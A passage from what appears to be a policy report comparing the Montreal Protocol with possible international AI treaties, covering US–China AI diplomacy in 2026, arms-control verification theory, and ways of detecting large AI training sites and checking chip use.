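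That perception took some work to establish. The Reagan administration's EPA wanted strong controls, but its Office of Management and Budget was sceptical. The President's Council of Economic Advisers ended the dispute with a study that found much lower costs and much higher benefits than officials had expected.

Sunstein then compares ozone with climate change, where the United States took the opposite position. In 1997 the Senate voted unanimously against any climate agreement that would harm the American economy or leave developing countries without commitments. Prominent projections put the worst damage from warming outside the United States, while the cuts agreed at Kyoto would have cost it more than any other country. European governments had urged caution on ozone, and Britain was worried about its chemical company ICI, but they favoured limits on greenhouse gas emissions. Two treaties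 are too few to isolate a cause, and Sunstein gives weight to public opinion and powerful companies as well as to national interest. Still, neither a general American dislike of treaties nor a general European fondness for them can explain both cases.

The trade ban mattered more to small or poor countries, whose own cuts did little to protect their people and looked expensive because their markets for refrigerators were growing. India was in roughly that position when it refused to join.

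### How easy the ozone problem was

Many people think the Protocol is a poor guide to harder problems. When Tom Dlal marked its anniversary in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader replied that ozone had been "an exceptionally easy problem to solve", with few plants, a concentrated industry and simple substitutes. Barrett writes that protecting the ozone layer appears easy "only in hindsight", but he adds in a footnote that the conditions were unusually favourable, because ozone loss harmed every country, the damage was large, the cost of replacing CFCs was modest, and the companies that made CFCs were well placed to make the replacements.

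Substitutes and costs were uncertain when the negotiators met. American industry had begun to change its position only in 1986, apparently after progress on safe substitutes, and engineers still regarded CFC-113 as essential for cleaning electronics. The United States proposed a 95 per cent cut and the European Community a freeze, and they compromised on 50 per cent. They would hardly have started so far apart if they had known the cuts would be cheap. The cuts ended up costing the United States less than even the $21 billion estimate because companies innovated. The treaty gave them more reason to do so by setting a deadline and creating a market.

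The estimates also show why uncertainty about substitutes did not stop the Americans from signing. Even if the true cost had been ten times higher, at $210 billion, the benefits to the United States of cutting CFCs on its own would still have been more than six times the cost. The reader's reply is therefore wrong about what people knew of the technology in 1987 but largely right about the payoffs, which are harder to reproduce.

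Another reader answered that AI is also concentrated, with a handful of frontier laboratories in one country, so pausing them for a while "wouldn't actually be that hard". That may be true administratively, but it leaves out whether that country's government would want to pause them.

### The value of a lead in AI

Governments have no agreed estimate of what restraint in AI would cost them. Wilkinson and colleagues cite a cautious forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by about 0.5 per cent in total over ten years. President Trump talks about much larger sums. After the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, he said he was open to "reasonable" rules but not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*).

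Both figures are based on treating AI as an industry, but Washington also treats it as a contest with a winner. Using his administration's new name for AI, "super intelligence" or SI, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States was ahead and had to stay ahead. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, after the September summit in Washington, Trump said that the country would not be "putting on brakes", that it led China by at least a year, and that he did not want to share its technology. VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". These statements are consistent with a government that puts its cost at 15.

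The lead may be smaller than he thinks. Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put the best American model 2.7 per cent ahead of its closest Chinese competitor in March 2026 on Arena, a ranking based on which of two answers users prefer. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in presenting the race as close, and users' preferences are a weak guide to a model's value in a war or a laboratory. But a government decides whether to join based on the lead it expects, and it can value a small lead that seems about to become decisive more than a large one that seems useless. In the game, the reluctant country values the lead at 10, but it would join a treaty that everyone else had joined if it valued the lead at less than 5.

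In AI, a government may also welcome a rival's restraint mainly because it can then move further ahead. With CFCs, no government gained when another country's citizens got skin cancer, so every country's cuts were welcome to all the rest. How attractive a limit on AI is to each country depends on its effect on the gap between them. A freeze on everyone's capability would suit the leader by preserving its lead, while a ceiling somewhere above today's best models would stop the leader first and let the follower catch up. Trump appears to expect the second kind, since he said that China wants to stop American progress precisely because the United States is ahead.

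Beijing's public position is more favorable to rules. In October, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for China and the United States to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)). A foreign ministry spokesman said the United Nations should have a central role (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). Xi told Trump that the two countries should avoid erecting barriers against each other and that their opportunities for cooperation were greater than their competition (Sputnik's *China, US Can Continue Dialogue on AI to Weigh Risks, Benefits* (2026)).

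A country that is behind loses less by calling for limits, and it gains if the talks bring access to chips and technology. China's calls for limits are therefore weak evidence of what it would accept. Wilkinson and colleagues judge that China cannot accept inspections that would give third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes. They also think the United States has no incentive to restrain its industry by international agreement when it could do so by domestic law. On their reading, China would still have reason to refuse an enforceable agreement even if the US lead disappeared.

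Countries without frontier developers have little production to give up, but they fear losing access to AI. Wilkinson and colleagues find that many poorer countries prioritize access to AI infrastructure and computing over writing their own rules, and that anxiety about access has also made middle powers less willing to govern AI strictly. The Protocol could win over such countries with money for new equipment. If the United States and China both rejected an AI treaty, these countries would have to side against their suppliers to join it.

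AI also lacks a safe substitute like those that replaced CFCs. Refrigerators without CFCs kept food just as cold, because the chemical's effect on ozone had nothing to do with cooling. An AI model's usefulness and its danger often come from the same ability. A model that finds security flaws for engineers to repair can also find them for attackers. Developers can restrict who uses such a model, or sell a less capable one, but users then lose some of what they wanted. If researchers found a reliable way to keep very capable models under control, that would work as a substitute, and states would give up much less by agreeing to restraint.

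### Shared fears and the US–China dialogue

Fear of accidents should push the payoffs the other way, since a disaster could hurt both powers, but its effect is weaker than it first seems. Suppose every country in the game becomes more frightened, so that one country's restraint is worth 2 to every country instead of 1. If the other nine have joined, the country with a cost of 15 would get 20 − 15 = 5 by joining and 18 − 9 = 9 by staying out. It still refuses, because the others' restraint protects it whether or not it joins.

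A state would change its mind about staying out if its own restraint protected it. If its own restraint were worth 7 to it and everyone else's were still worth 1, joining would bring 9 + 7 − 15 = 1, against 0 outside. The United States was in this position on CFCs, and it could be again if American officials came to think that an American laboratory was the most likely source of an AI disaster on American soil. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent instead blames Chinese models for AI-based attacks and says the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. A government that believes this will speed up AI development as it becomes more afraid.

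Rival governments share some fears that are not about each other. Before the talks began, Bessent said they could cover uncontrollable autonomous agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, names misuse by non-state actors as the first and perhaps most promising area for cooperation. Neither government gains if a terrorist group can design a pathogen, and safeguards against this require a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead.

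American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume talks.

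In September, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which match closely except that the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government kept "AI". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. This matters because warning the other side about an accident also reveals a weakness, so a government that has a choice may prefer to say nothing.

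The two governments scheduled their next exchange for November. That month, Bessent said that they had launched the dialogue and were setting up the channel. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Neither AsiaOne's report on the Shenzhen meeting of 19 November nor Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) mentions a separate session of the dialogue. The month's most concrete public result was the two presidents' unwritten understanding on human control of military AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they have yet to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough.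 Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

None of this requires either country to give up any capability. Bessent told CNBC that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, and China had objected. The agreements are possible because they require little of either side. They could still be useful, since a hotline could stop one side from mistaking a malfunction for an attack, but they are not evidence that either government would accept a limit on training.

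Even keeping the promise about human control could become a military disadvantage. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their adversaries. He agrees with the two presidents' understanding and warns that, without defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI's recommendations. A state that kept the promise might then act more slowly than an enemy that had broken it.

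### Waiting for a crisis

If the payoffs from joining are unfavourable, a crisis might change them. Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for the London policy institute Chatham House, argue that rapid progress on global AI governance may become possible only when a crisis makes inaction too damaging. They expect a crisis to shorten the time governments take to decide, weaken the actors who can block a decision, and make coordination look like a solution. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 led to international nuclear safety rules, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Financial Stability Board and stricter capital requirements for banks. Wilkinson and colleagues cite the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning that a crisis can also produce poor coordination, and stress that governments do best when institutions and technical expertise already exist.

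The ozone hole is only a partial example of a crisis leading to agreement, because states signed the Vienna Convention in March 1985 and the British team did not publish its discovery until May. The US government based its estimates of the benefits on skin cancers and cataracts over more than a century, which would have justified action even without the hole. The discovery probably added urgency in 1987, but its clearest effect came later, in the move to a complete phase-out. By then the parties had a treaty and a procedure for tightening its limits, which they could use to respond. This supports the Chatham House advice to prepare agreements in advance more than it supports the claim that states need a crisis before they will agree. The Kigali Amendment also counts against that claim, since the parties adopted it without a comparable shock.

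Crises often produce modest obligations. Within five months of Chernobyl, states adopted a convention that requires a government to notify other countries of a nuclear accident that could affect them, but it did not require anyone to close a reactor. The United States and China have already agreed to set up an incident channel for AI without a disaster, and a crisis might bring little more than a stronger version of it.

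A few scientists discovered the ozone hole, and the discovery set no government against another. Measurements settled the cause within a few years, and no country stood to gain from denying it for long. An AI crisis could be much harder to interpret. Investigators might disagree about which model had caused the damage or whether someone had intended it, and each government would have reasons to prefer one answer. If Washington traced a disaster to a Chinese laboratory, or Beijing to an American one, either government could conclude that it had to stay ahead.

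## Opacity in earlier arms control

Two governments can both want to limit a weapon and still fail to agree, because neither can check the other's compliance without learning things the other needs to hide. This has happened often in more than a century of arms negotiations.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why the world spent about 2.2 per cent of its output on armed forces in 2016 when rivals could in principle negotiate the outcome that arming would bring about and keep the money. They think the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, can't be the whole answer, because a state that wanted to prove its compliance could let inspectors in. Such a state often refuses, because an inspector who can confirm that a base holds no banned weapons can also work out how to attack the base.

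### How much inspection a deal needs and can bear

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could arm in secret and another watches it. The watcher rewards restraint with concessions and withdraws them if it discovers cheating. It can discover cheating because the arming succeeds and the new weapon becomes obvious, or because it detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, the watched state will not cheat if

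(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

where λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds, τ is the chance that the watcher detects an unfinished attempt, S is the value of the concessions, G is what the new weapon would be worth, and k is the cost of trying.

With invented values of λ = 0.1, S = 10, G = 40 and k = 1, the right side is 3 and the left side is 1 + 9τ, so the watcher has to detect at least 22 per cent of unfinished attempts. If its satellites and spies detect 30 per cent, the two states need no inspections. If they detect only 10 per cent, the watched state has to open up until detection reaches 22 per cent. If the weapon is quicker to build, so that λ is 0.2, the right side rises to 7, the left side becomes 2 + 8τ, and the watcher needs to detect 62.5 per cent.

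Openness also has an upper limit. Beyond some point, the inspecting state learns so much about the other's forces that it would gain more by attacking or by building up its own forces than by keeping the deal. If that point comes at a detection rate of 50 per cent, the two states can agree on any level of inspection between 22 and 50 per cent for the slower weapon, but no level would work for the faster one. If inspections revealed nothing useful except whether a state was complying, there would be no upper limit, and in the model the states would always reach a deal, however great the temptation to cheat.

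The limits of inspection depend on the weapon and the state. Inspectors can check a ban on producing nuclear explosive material by visiting a small number of large plants, but checking a ban on assembling that material into bombs could require access to any military base. Admitting inspectors reveals little about a country where the press already reports on the army and private firms own the sites, but much more about one with a secretive government.

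In the 1990s, Iraq faced a trade-off between proving that it had disarmed and protecting Saddam Hussein. It had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam, and weapons could plausibly have been hidden in the palaces where he lived. The CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams while the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. Captured recordings show Saddam and his officials discussing the danger that inspections posed to the regime. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the war would not have happened without the trade-off. That is hard to establish, because Iraq also planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, and the United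 States might have wanted Saddam gone anyway.

The evidence from the years between the world wars is easier to interpret, because the same governments negotiated over several weapons. The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies could count the hulls. Limits on aircraft would have needed inspectors, since a factory making airliners could switch to bombers. Britain objected to such inspections partly because they would have revealed its low military stocks, and France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

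Negotiators can sometimes design inspections that reveal less. In the early 1980s the United States proposed that inspectors enforcing a ban on intermediate-range missiles could visit any missile site at any time. It later realised it could not accept such visits itself. In the second round of talks it proposed access to a single factory, with a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the gate was a banned type without revealing how the other missiles worked. The two sides signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987.

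### Two properties and four zones

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe ask which features of a technology make this trade-off mild or severe. Starting from the fact that almost every weapon has a civilian counterpart, they rate each technology on two properties.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. When it is low, a government can see an activity and still not know whether it breaks the agreement, which creates a detection problem. Vaynman and Volpe judge distinguishability by four attributes. The first is physical characteristics. A battleship has heavy armour and large guns that a cargo ship lacks, while many dangerous microbes also have peaceful uses. The second is whether military and civilian products share a development pathway, as when the same equipment makes both. The third is whether deployment patterns differ, for instance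 if the army keeps its rockets underground and the space agency does not. The fourth is conversion speed, since a slow switch from civilian to military use gives other states time to notice.

Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use a technology. It has two attributes, the technology's range of uses and its marginal cost (the cost of one more unit). Small drones are cheap and widespread, whereas nuclear plants are expensive and separate from other activities. High integration creates a disclosure problem, because an inspector who examines one item also learns about similar items and whatever is nearby. Vaynman and Volpe grade military and civilian integration separately and assume that governments care most about protecting military secrets.

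Grading each of the two properties as high or low gives four zones. Vaynman and Volpe tested what happens in each zone by examining 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or as vehicles for weapons since the Industrial Revolution. Some technologies changed zones over time, so the study covers 29 episodes.

| Zone | Properties | Episodes | What states managed to agree | How far Vaynman and Volpe think the episodes support the theory |
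|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Easy to tell apart, low integration | 2, including long-range rockets since 1970 | Limits, with or without inspections | 2 strong |
| Detection problem | Hard to tell apart, low integration | 6, including nuclear technology | Inspection regimes for nuclear and chemical weapons, an early ban on using biological weapons, and nothing for the other three | 4 strong, 2 neutral |
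| Disclosure problem | Easy to tell apart, high integration | 16, including warships and aircraft | Limits checked by spying or by restricted inspections, and some that victors imposed | 13 strong, 3 neutral |
| Dead zone | Hard to tell apart, high integration | 5, including cyber weapons and modern drones | Nothing except the Biological Weapons Convention | 4 strong, 1 moderate |

More than half of the episodes fall in the disclosure zone, and most concern conventional weapons. States that limited these weapons usually avoided inspections or restricted where inspectors could go. The Korean armistice confined inspectors to named ports of entry, and the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe limited when and where they could visit. The INF Treaty ended inspections after a set period and left the two sides to rely on their own intelligence.

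### Missiles, nuclear fuel and satellites

In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. American satellites could already photograph the main Soviet launch sites, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and facilities for spacecraft and missiles, so the photographs did little to show which a site was being used for. Washington asked to inspect both missile and space sites, Moscow refused, and the talks failed.

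By the late 1960s the Soviet armed forces were putting missiles in underground silos, while space rockets grew larger and stayed on well-known pads above ground. In a 1971 estimate, American intelligence could tell the two programmes apart. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and in 1972 the two countries agreed their first limits on long-range missiles in the SALT I talks.

Coe and Vaynman attribute the same change to better satellites, whereas Vaynman and Volpe argue that it had little to do with satellites and came from the rockets themselves. (Jane Vaynman is an author of both studies.) The two explanations are partly compatible, since a government can easily tell silos from launch pads only if it can photograph them. But they have different implications for a technology whose permitted and prohibited versions look alike. Better cameras would help only if there were some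 visible difference to record.

Civilian and military production of nuclear fuel never became easy to tell apart, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. The CIA warned in 1957 that a country with a large civilian programme would need relatively little extra investment to start a weapons programme. The Non-Proliferation Treaty therefore leaves fuel production legal and has IAEA inspectors check what it is for.

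Vaynman and Volpe argue that states accepted these inspections because nuclear plants are isolated, so someone who inspects a reactor learns almost nothing about tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal nuclear know-how, but they raised no concern about secrets outside the nuclear industry. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

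The inspections have been better at monitoring known plants than at finding unknown ones. Iraq was a party to the treaty and still hid much of its nuclear weapons programme until after its defeat in 1991. The IAEA responded in 1997 with a model agreement that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. Vaynman and Volpe's theory is mainly about cheating at known sites and applies less to hidden ones.

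Space technology moved in the opposite direction from missiles. In the 1960s American intelligence could tell what Soviet satellites were for, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without providing for inspections there. During the 1970s engineers built spacecraft that could manoeuvre alongside others and dock with them, and a craft that can repair a satellite can also wreck it. Armed forces came to rely on satellites for navigation and targeting, and companies used them for shipping and surveying.

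The superpowers tried to limit anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89, and failed each time. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the Shuttle was civilian but could not prove that it would never serve as a weapon. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify, because systems built for other purposes could attack satellites. It also said that inspections would expose too much about American military and civilian activity in space.

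The two superpowers signed SALT II, a further limit on long-range missiles, in June 1979, while their anti-satellite talks were making no progress. The governments and their relations were the same in both negotiations, so hostility alone does not explain why only one produced a treaty. The anti-satellite talks had also stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December, which some historians blame for the talks' failure.

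### Chemical and biological weapons

The nerve agent sarin and the common industrial chemical ethylene glycol are both clear, colourless, odourless liquids. A factory can often switch between harmless and deadly products. Armies kept chemical weapons in specialised units, so military integration was low. Civilian integration was very high because almost every industry buys chemicals.

Western states insisted on inspections when negotiations for a complete ban on chemical weapons began in 1980, and the Soviet Union accepted them in 1987. Negotiators then had to decide how to check thousands of civilian plants. Companies wanted to protect trade secrets, and governments wanted to protect unrelated military sites. In their online appendix, Vaynman and Volpe describe the compromise in the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Inspectors can enter any site, but the host can lock data in a safe and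 cover sensitive equipment. The chemical industry helped write these procedures. It was used to safety inspectors, and by then many of its processes were old enough to involve few valuable secrets.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the inspections, confirmed in 2023 that the parties had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. It has had more trouble with undeclared weapons. Syria joined in 2013, and the organisation's investigators later found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine in 2017.

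Biological weapons have the same grades as chemical weapons in Vaynman and Volpe's scheme, at least since the 1950s. They are hard to tell apart from civilian products, isolated within the armed forces and closely tied to a large civilian industry. The same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, according to an article in War on the Rocks. Yet the drafters of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 deliberately left out inspections, because the Soviet Union would not have accepted them. The United States had already decided to give up its own biological weapons, which it considered of little military use. It assumed that the Soviet Union would have little reason to cheat, but the Soviet Union expanded its programme.

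Later talks on adding inspections had failed by 2002. Biotechnology companies strongly opposed inspections because they were competing over new discoveries and an inspector could have seen unpublished work. War on the Rocks attributes the failure partly to ordinary political disputes over commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls. The first two look much like the disclosure problem, because in both a state or a company feared what inspectors would learn.

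### How far the evidence supports the theory

Vaynman and Volpe judge that 23 of the 29 episodes strongly support their theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. The neutral ones are early firearms and hypersonic vehicles, which states had other reasons not to limit, and airships, railcars and torpedoes, where victors imposed limits on a defeated enemy. After the First World War, Allied inspectors entered German factories whether or not Germany wanted to protect its secrets. They still struggled to tell military from civilian machinery, and one company made artillery under cover of its railway business. Powerful states can therefore force a weaker one to disclose its secrets, but their inspectors may still fail to detect violations.

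Some of that support comes from predictions that would be hard to contradict. In the detection zone the theory predicts modest prospects, so both the failed missile freeze of 1964 and the successful Non-Proliferation Treaty count as strong support. One of the four strong cases in the dead zone is motor vehicles, on which states reached no agreement. Vaynman and Volpe exclude semiconductors and powerful computers from the data because they are not weapons, and add that states have had little reason to restrict them. States may have had little reason to restrict motor vehicles either. Without motor vehicles, the evidence that the dead zone defeats agreements comes from cyber weapons, drones, satellites and biological weapons, and states did sign a treaty on biological weapons.

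The comparison of chemical and biological weapons raises a different problem. Their grades are identical, so the grades cannot explain why only one treaty has inspections. Vaynman and Volpe place each case by whether military or commercial concerns prevailed in the negotiations, which is already part of the outcome. Their own account suggests that a better test, which an analyst could apply beforehand, is how valuable and how recent the industry's secrets are. An inspector could learn little of commercial value from a mature chemical plant but a great deal from a biotechnology laboratory.

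Sceptics of arms control think politics matters more than technology. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, draws on the strategist Colin Gray's book *House of Cards* and doubts that hostile states will limit weapons they consider critical to their goals. It also argues that Washington tends to overlook violations to preserve an agreement. The fate of several treaties supports part of this view. The US Senate never ratified SALT II. HCSS (2024), a Dutch research centre, notes that the United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed surveillance flights, in 2020. In the INF case, American officials said they had detected a banned Russian missile, but this did not bring Russia back into compliance.

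Politics can also make an agreement possible. Vaynman's later book, according to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), explains how uncertainty caused by a change of leader or by social unrest can lead rivals to negotiate. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, describes how politics can discourage negotiation. Officials in Washington, Beijing and Moscow have to worry that if they seem eager for an agreement, the other side will demand concessions on something else, such as Ukraine.

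None of this contradicts Vaynman and Volpe, who claim only that technology has a separate effect when other things are equal. The talks of 1979 are good evidence for such an effect. But they also show that it mainly concerns which limits governments can check, since the missile treaty the governments did sign never took legal force.

### Where CFCs fit

The data set covers only weapons, but the same questions apply to CFCs with one change. The parties to the Montreal Protocol had to distinguish banned from permitted production, rather than military from civilian use. This was fairly easy because they eventually banned almost every use, so a firm with newly made CFC-11 could rarely claim a legitimate purpose. The main exception is production for feedstock, which remains legal and requires governments to trust figures about what happened to the chemical afterwards.

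Integration was much higher than the treaty's success might suggest. Refrigerators, cars, foam and electronics depended on CFCs, and armed forces used halons to put out fires in aircraft and tanks. On Vaynman and Volpe's grading, CFCs would probably belong in the disclosure zone, with warships, rather than in the permissive zone. Disclosure did not become a serious problem, because compliance could be checked without factory visits. Governments reported annual tonnages, which reveal little about how a plant works, and scientists could check the world total from air samples.

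In 1993 the parties dropped a proposed ban on importing goods made with CFCs but not containing them. That ban would have come much closer to the dead zone, because checking it would have meant sending inspectors into electronics factories across the world.

### AI in the dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe conclude that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges". They expect military AI systems to look like civilian ones because the signs of intended use lie inside the software, so an inspector would need access to the system's workings to find them. But AI is also becoming part of many weapons and products, so a government would fear that even limited access could reveal something about all of them. *Dual Use Deception*, a summary of their work from CISAC at Stanford University, places AI foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other products,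 in the dead zone along with cyber weapons and space systems.

Frontier developers also have recent, valuable secrets, which puts them closer to biotechnology companies than to chemical companies in the 1990s. As the theory would lead one to expect, China is reluctant to let outsiders see model weights and training methods.

The verdict is nevertheless a forecast, and the data support it only indirectly. Vaynman and Volpe leave out technologies that mainly improve other weapons, a category in which they place AI. They also write about limits on military uses, whereas a treaty could limit every training run above a certain size, whatever its purpose. Inspectors would then not need to tell military models from civilian ones. The Montreal Protocol avoided a similar difficulty by banning the chemicals for nearly everyone, though a general limit on AI would cost far more. Some researchers argue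 that large training runs use enough compute for outsiders to notice. Even so, inspectors inside a data centre might learn about chip designs, customers and military work, so the disclosure problem would remain unless someone devised an equivalent of the INF sensor.

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states manage behaviour instead of limiting capabilities. A treaty that did this would prohibit certain acts but let states build and own the technology, so other states would need to observe only the effects. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, for example, banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their production. The United States took a similar approach to satellites in April 2022, promising not to conduct destructive tests of ground-launched missiles against them. Such tests scatter debris that other countries can track. The American Academy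 of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* expects future agreements to include both limits on capabilities that states can monitor and rules against behaviour that could escalate a conflict.

The drawback, as Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge, is that states can respond only after the damage is done. They think this may be tolerable because it avoids some of the worst information problems. For AI, whether it is tolerable depends on whether anyone can see the prohibited act and identify who did it. In November 2026, Trump and Xi reached an unwritten understanding that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI. This is a rule about behaviour, but an outsider who observes a missile strike cannot tell whether an officer weighed the decision or simply approved a machine's recommendation. Investigators may also be unable to trace a cyberattack to the model that planned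 it. Even where they can, waiting for the damage may be acceptable for an attack on a bank, but not for the release of a pathogen designed with AI.

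## What outsiders can observe about AI development

States that limit AI by treaty would need a way to detect when someone trains a powerful model. They would also want to know what the finished model can do and, after an accident or attack, whose model was involved. These facts are harder to establish than the comparable facts about CFCs were. Training is the easiest part to observe, as long as it takes thousands of chips in one place.

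### Chips, power and cooling

A cluster of AI chips turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, so a large one needs conspicuous cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how this evidence weakens as sites get smaller, measuring their size in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

Ten thousand H100 chips draw about 10 megawatts and need rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, although the building could cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones, so towers beside a small building stand out from above. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

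In one test, a program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and none of the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their detection limit of about 10,000 chips rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They also think a government determined to hide 10,000 to 100,000 chips might succeed.

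Electricity records help a little in identifying data centres. Data centres draw power steadily day and night, unlike offices, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Foreign utilities would also have to hand over the records.

Whether small sites matter depends on the treaty's compute ceiling. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten surveyed would prohibit training runs above a fixed amount of compute, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The table shows how many chips a developer would need to reach various ceilings in 100 days if each chip sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second and drew a kilowatt. Real H100s sustain less, so a developer would need more chips than the table shows.

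| Ceiling (FLOP) | Chips needed | Power | What a satellite could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 116,000 | 116 MW | A very large site, difficult to hide |
| 10²⁶ | 11,600 | 12 MW | Cooling towers on an unusually small building |
| 10²⁵ | 1,160 | 1.2 MW | Cooling units like those of a hospital |
| 10²⁴ | 116 | 0.12 MW | Nothing distinctive |

A ceiling of 10²⁶ operations is about the lowest that satellites could help enforce, and only if the developer trains quickly. A developer that took a full year would need only 3,200 chips, which would draw about 3 megawatts.

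Inspectors could also count the chips. Only a handful of companies can make them, so Koopmanschap and Barten think the parties could track each new chip from the factory to a monitored site. They would then have to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty began. That search would be hard. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings housing only 15 per cent of them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. Running all of those at one site would take roughly a gigawatt, which would be very hard to conceal, so hidden chips are more likely to be spread across many smaller sites.

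Researchers knew total global CFC-11 emissions before they knew the source. By contrast, outsiders can see a large AI site directly, but no atmospheric measurement shows the total computation done by the chips inside.

### Six ways to check what the chips are doing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) starts from a rule that anyone with thousands of AI chips must declare them and what they are used for. An inspector would have to confirm that the declared work happened, that it followed the rules, that the chips did nothing else, and that nobody had left a large cluster undeclared. A cheat would exploit the weakest of these checks, so the system would be about as reliable as that check.

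They describe six largely independent methods, which they call layers. Any one could in principle cover all four checks, and several together would make up for each other's failures.

| Layer | What it measures | What it could disclose | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Which code, data and model each chip used | Only a test result if the security holds, and potentially the model itself if it fails | Early versions exist, but experts have broken similar ones |
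| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips | Model and user data, unless the device keeps them locked in | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware, and the analysis is unsolved |
| Physical sensors, with re-runs of sample work | Power, temperature and electromagnetic signals, and whether declared results can be reproduced | The pace and volume of work, and also weights and data if the computers used for re-runs leak | Sensors could be added to existing chips, but the analysis is unsolved |
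| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know and choose to report | Anything an employee reveals beyond the agreed subject | Could start soon, with unknown effectiveness |
| Interviews with staff | Admissions and inconsistent accounts | The same, limited by agreed questions | Could start soon, with unknown effectiveness |
| National intelligence | Whatever spies and intercepted communications reveal | Anything the agency can find, with no agreed limit | Already in use, but unequal between states |

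The first layer relies mainly on two security features. Secure boot makes a chip run only approved system software, which can then sign a record showing which code and data produced a model. Confidential computing lets an inspector's program test a model inside a protected part of the chip and release only the result, so neither side sees the other's material. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential testing with the AI developer Anthropic and OpenMined, which makes privacy software.

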